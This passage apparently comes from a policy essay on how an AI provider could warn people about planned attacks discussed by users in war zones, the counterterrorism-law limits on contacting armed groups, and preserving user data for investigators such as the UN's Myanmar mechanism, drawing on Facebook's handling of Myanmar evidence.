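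An AI provider would find this harder than Hala did, because it seldom knows anyone in the town. Strangers may ignore a message from an American company, and the bomber may be one of the traders. If the provider warns an aid worker instead, soldiers may ask how she knew about the bomb and conclude that she has friends among the rebels. Aid organisations depend on every side believing that they do not pass on intelligence. A provider should therefore contact only organisations that have agreed to this in advance.

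If rebels control the town, the mayor may be one of them, and a warning to the mayor could also break counterterrorism law. The ICRC objects that some states make it a crime to deal with a listed group or even to be present where one operates. The UN's exemption for aid would not protect the provider, because it covers only asset freezes and specified categories of organisation, according to the International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* (2024). States would have to write a separate exemption for warnings.

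India's ambassador said the country abstained from the vote on the UN exemption because listed groups in its region had posed as charities to raise money and recruit fighters. A rebel group could also pose as a charity to get onto a provider's contact list, and would then learn which of its members' plans the provider had noticed. The Security Council asked aid organisations to make reasonable efforts to limit what listed groups gain from their work, and a provider could vet its contacts to a similar standard.

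### Preserving the data for an investigator

The UN Human Rights Council created the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) in 2018 to collect evidence of serious international crimes for use in court. That August, Facebook removed many pages linked to the Myanmar army and kept the data. Two years later Nicholas Koumjian, the IIMM's head, complained that the company held highly relevant evidence and had shared none of it (JURIST, *Facebook has not shared evidence of Myanmar crimes*, 2020). Facebook handed over a first set of data about two weeks later (Reuters, *Facebook shares data on Myanmar with United Nations investigators*, 2020). By September 2022 it had provided millions of items from networks of accounts it had closed, according to the news site Rappler.

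IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) describes 43 pages that Facebook had removed, most of them for hiding who ran them. Investigators found from the data that the pages often shared administrators and IP addresses, which the posts alone could not have shown. They concluded that the pages formed one network with clear ties to the army. A government that received such data during the campaign could have suppressed it.

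Facebook refused to give the same kind of evidence to The Gambia, which had brought the genocide case against Myanmar. In Opinio Juris' *Q & A with Facebook on Myanmar* (2020), Miranda Sissons, Facebook's human rights director, explained that the Stored Communications Act has no exception for international justice and that The Gambia had no data-sharing agreement with the United States. She argued that if Facebook made an exception for The Gambia, it would struggle to refuse countries such as Russia. However, Facebook was voluntarily disclosing data to the IIMM, and she said this could make the data available for the genocide case too. A law could remove doubt about such disclosures by letting providers give evidence to recognised international investigators.

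The IIMM is a better recipient than a conflict party because it investigates every side. Koumjian (2026) reported in *Statement at the 63rd Regular Session of the Human Rights Council* that it had evidence from more than 1,600 sources, including over 750 witness testimonies, and had supplied much of the evidence in the genocide case. Both Myanmar and The Gambia relied extensively on its material at the hearings in January, according to IIMM (2026). But it received only 73 percent of its approved budget in 2025 and expected to cut a fifth of the staff paid from that budget in 2026, according to UN Geneva (2025), which also mentions cybersecurity threats. A hacker who broke into its files could find names that a provider had withheld from the army.

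The UN has set up comparable bodies for only a few conflicts, so in many wars a provider would have to store the data without knowing who might ask for it. Deleting the data also has drawbacks. BNI's *Report says digital platforms failed Myanmar independent media during junta elections* quotes an editor in Myanmar who complained that platforms help murderers hide the evidence by removing coverage of the war.

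Preserving the market bomber's conversation might help convict him or his commanders, but it would not protect the people shopping on Saturday. A provider could preserve it and also warn the police. The provider would have little reason to keep the convoy attacker's conversation for war crimes investigators unless he also planned to harm civilians or prisoners. Deleting that conversation after a fixed period would keep it from the army if soldiers later seized the provider's local office or a court ordered the company to hand over its records.
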